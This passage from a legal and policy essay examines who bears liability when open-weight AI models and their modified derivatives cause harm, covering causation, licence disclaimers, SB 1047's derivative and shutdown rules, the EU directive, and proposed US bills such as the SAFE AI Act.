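Causation may be an even bigger obstacle for victims. In the earlier example of marginal risk, criminals used Larch in 30 break-ins, but its release caused only four of them. Each victim normally has to show that the release more likely than not caused their break-in, and the chance for any one victim is only 4 in 30, or about 13%. On a strict reading of that standard, all 30 would lose, even though four would have been safe if the developer had kept the weights private.

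The closest recent case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a companion chatbot and a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product and let claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. That could matter to any developer whose model is used in another company's product. However, the ruling was preliminary, and the chatbot was not a modified version of a published model.

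Congress could also change who pays in the clinic case. The Independent describes a 2025 Republican bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, that would keep doctors and other professionals liable for errors they make with AI, while developers that disclosed how their systems work could get protection. A developer that already publishes a great deal about its model would benefit. The clinic would then carry nearly all the liability, even for a fault it had no practical way of finding.

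### What a licence disclaimer does

Open licences, including the MIT licence that DeepSeek mostly uses, commonly provide software "as is" and disclaim its authors' liability. Such a term may stop the clinic from recovering its losses from Larch Mini's developer, but it doesn't bind the clinic's patient, who never accepted the licence. American courts also often refuse to enforce disclaimers in cases of gross negligence or deliberate harm.

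The EU's directive is stricter, because no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. It does let a very small software company and a larger manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't recover compensation from the software company if the software turns out to be defective. A licence can therefore affect how businesses divide the cost of compensation, but not the injured person's right to it.

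A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would go further in American states. It would prohibit liability waivers and cancel contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also make these developers liable for catastrophic harm even without proof of negligence or a defect. Open developers would then lose their best defence, which is that they were not careless in releasing the model.

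### How SB 1047 treated derivatives

California came close to settling some of these questions in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This duty would have extended to derivatives, including versions other people had modified.

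A modifier took over the developer's duties only by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. An anonymous person who spent $50 removing a model's refusals would have fallen far below both thresholds, so the developer would have had to account for that kind of tampering before release.

SB 1047 therefore treated release as an exercise of control, but only for very large models and very serious harms. It wouldn't have helped any of the victims in the three cases. Critics said even reasonable care was too heavy a burden, because a developer could never be confident that nobody would misuse its model. Supporters replied that the standard didn't require certainty and already applied to developers under existing law.

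The shutdown duty changed most for open models. The bill originally required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but a developer that had published its weights couldn't shut down other people's copies. After open-source developers objected, legislators limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The final bill still required developers to take care over what others might do with copies they couldn't shut down.

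Newsom objected to a different part of the bill. He criticised it for selecting models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. The bill's treatment of derivatives is still a useful precedent, though its $10 million threshold, like the EU's one-third rule, misses dangerous modifications that fall below it.

### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

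Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections. According to Hashim and colleagues, the later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

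This clause seems to be written for autonomous agents, and it fits some of the three cases better than others. The gang meant to break into the hospital, so the attack was hardly an unintended action by the model. Deleting the photographs was unintended, but the victim was the reseller's own customer and may not count as a third party. The clinic's bad advice was also unintended, but the clause covers it only if advice counts as an action.

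In the last two cases, a court would also have to decide whose model it was. If a derivative still belongs to the original developer, Larch Mini's developer could be liable for the results of training it knew nothing about. If it belongs to the modifier, a small clinic could face liability that legislators designed for frontier laboratories. The drafters could avoid both problems by making whoever introduced the fault liable, with the developer sharing liability if it had failed to warn of a known weakness.

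Other proposals start from a duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also considering a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A duty to prevent foreseeable harm could be demanding for open developers, because much of the tampering with their models is foreseeable.

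### When only the developer can be found

When several parties are liable for the same harm and one can't be found, liability rules determine who covers the missing party's share. Suppose a court awards the injured hospital patient $1 million, and finds the anonymous modifier 80% responsible and Larch Mini's developer 20%. If each pays only its own share, the patient gets $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the developer. The developer may then seek $800,000 from the modifier, but can't recover it unless the modifier is identified.

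The EU's directive uses joint and several liability. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would also allow it, and the Institute for Law & AI recommends it to Congress so that the costs fall on those responsible and most able to prevent the harm. The rule is easy to defend when the parties are the clinic and the developer, because both can appear in court and argue about their shares. When the modifier is anonymous, the developer may have to pay all the damages for a stranger's crime, though only if the developer was itself liable for something.

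The alternative is to leave most of the loss with the patient, who had less control than anyone. A public compensation fund would avoid both outcomes. The EU's directive lets member states use one when no one is liable or the liable parties can't pay, but doesn't require them to set one up. A fund could charge developers according to the danger of the models they publish, though someone would first have to measure that danger.
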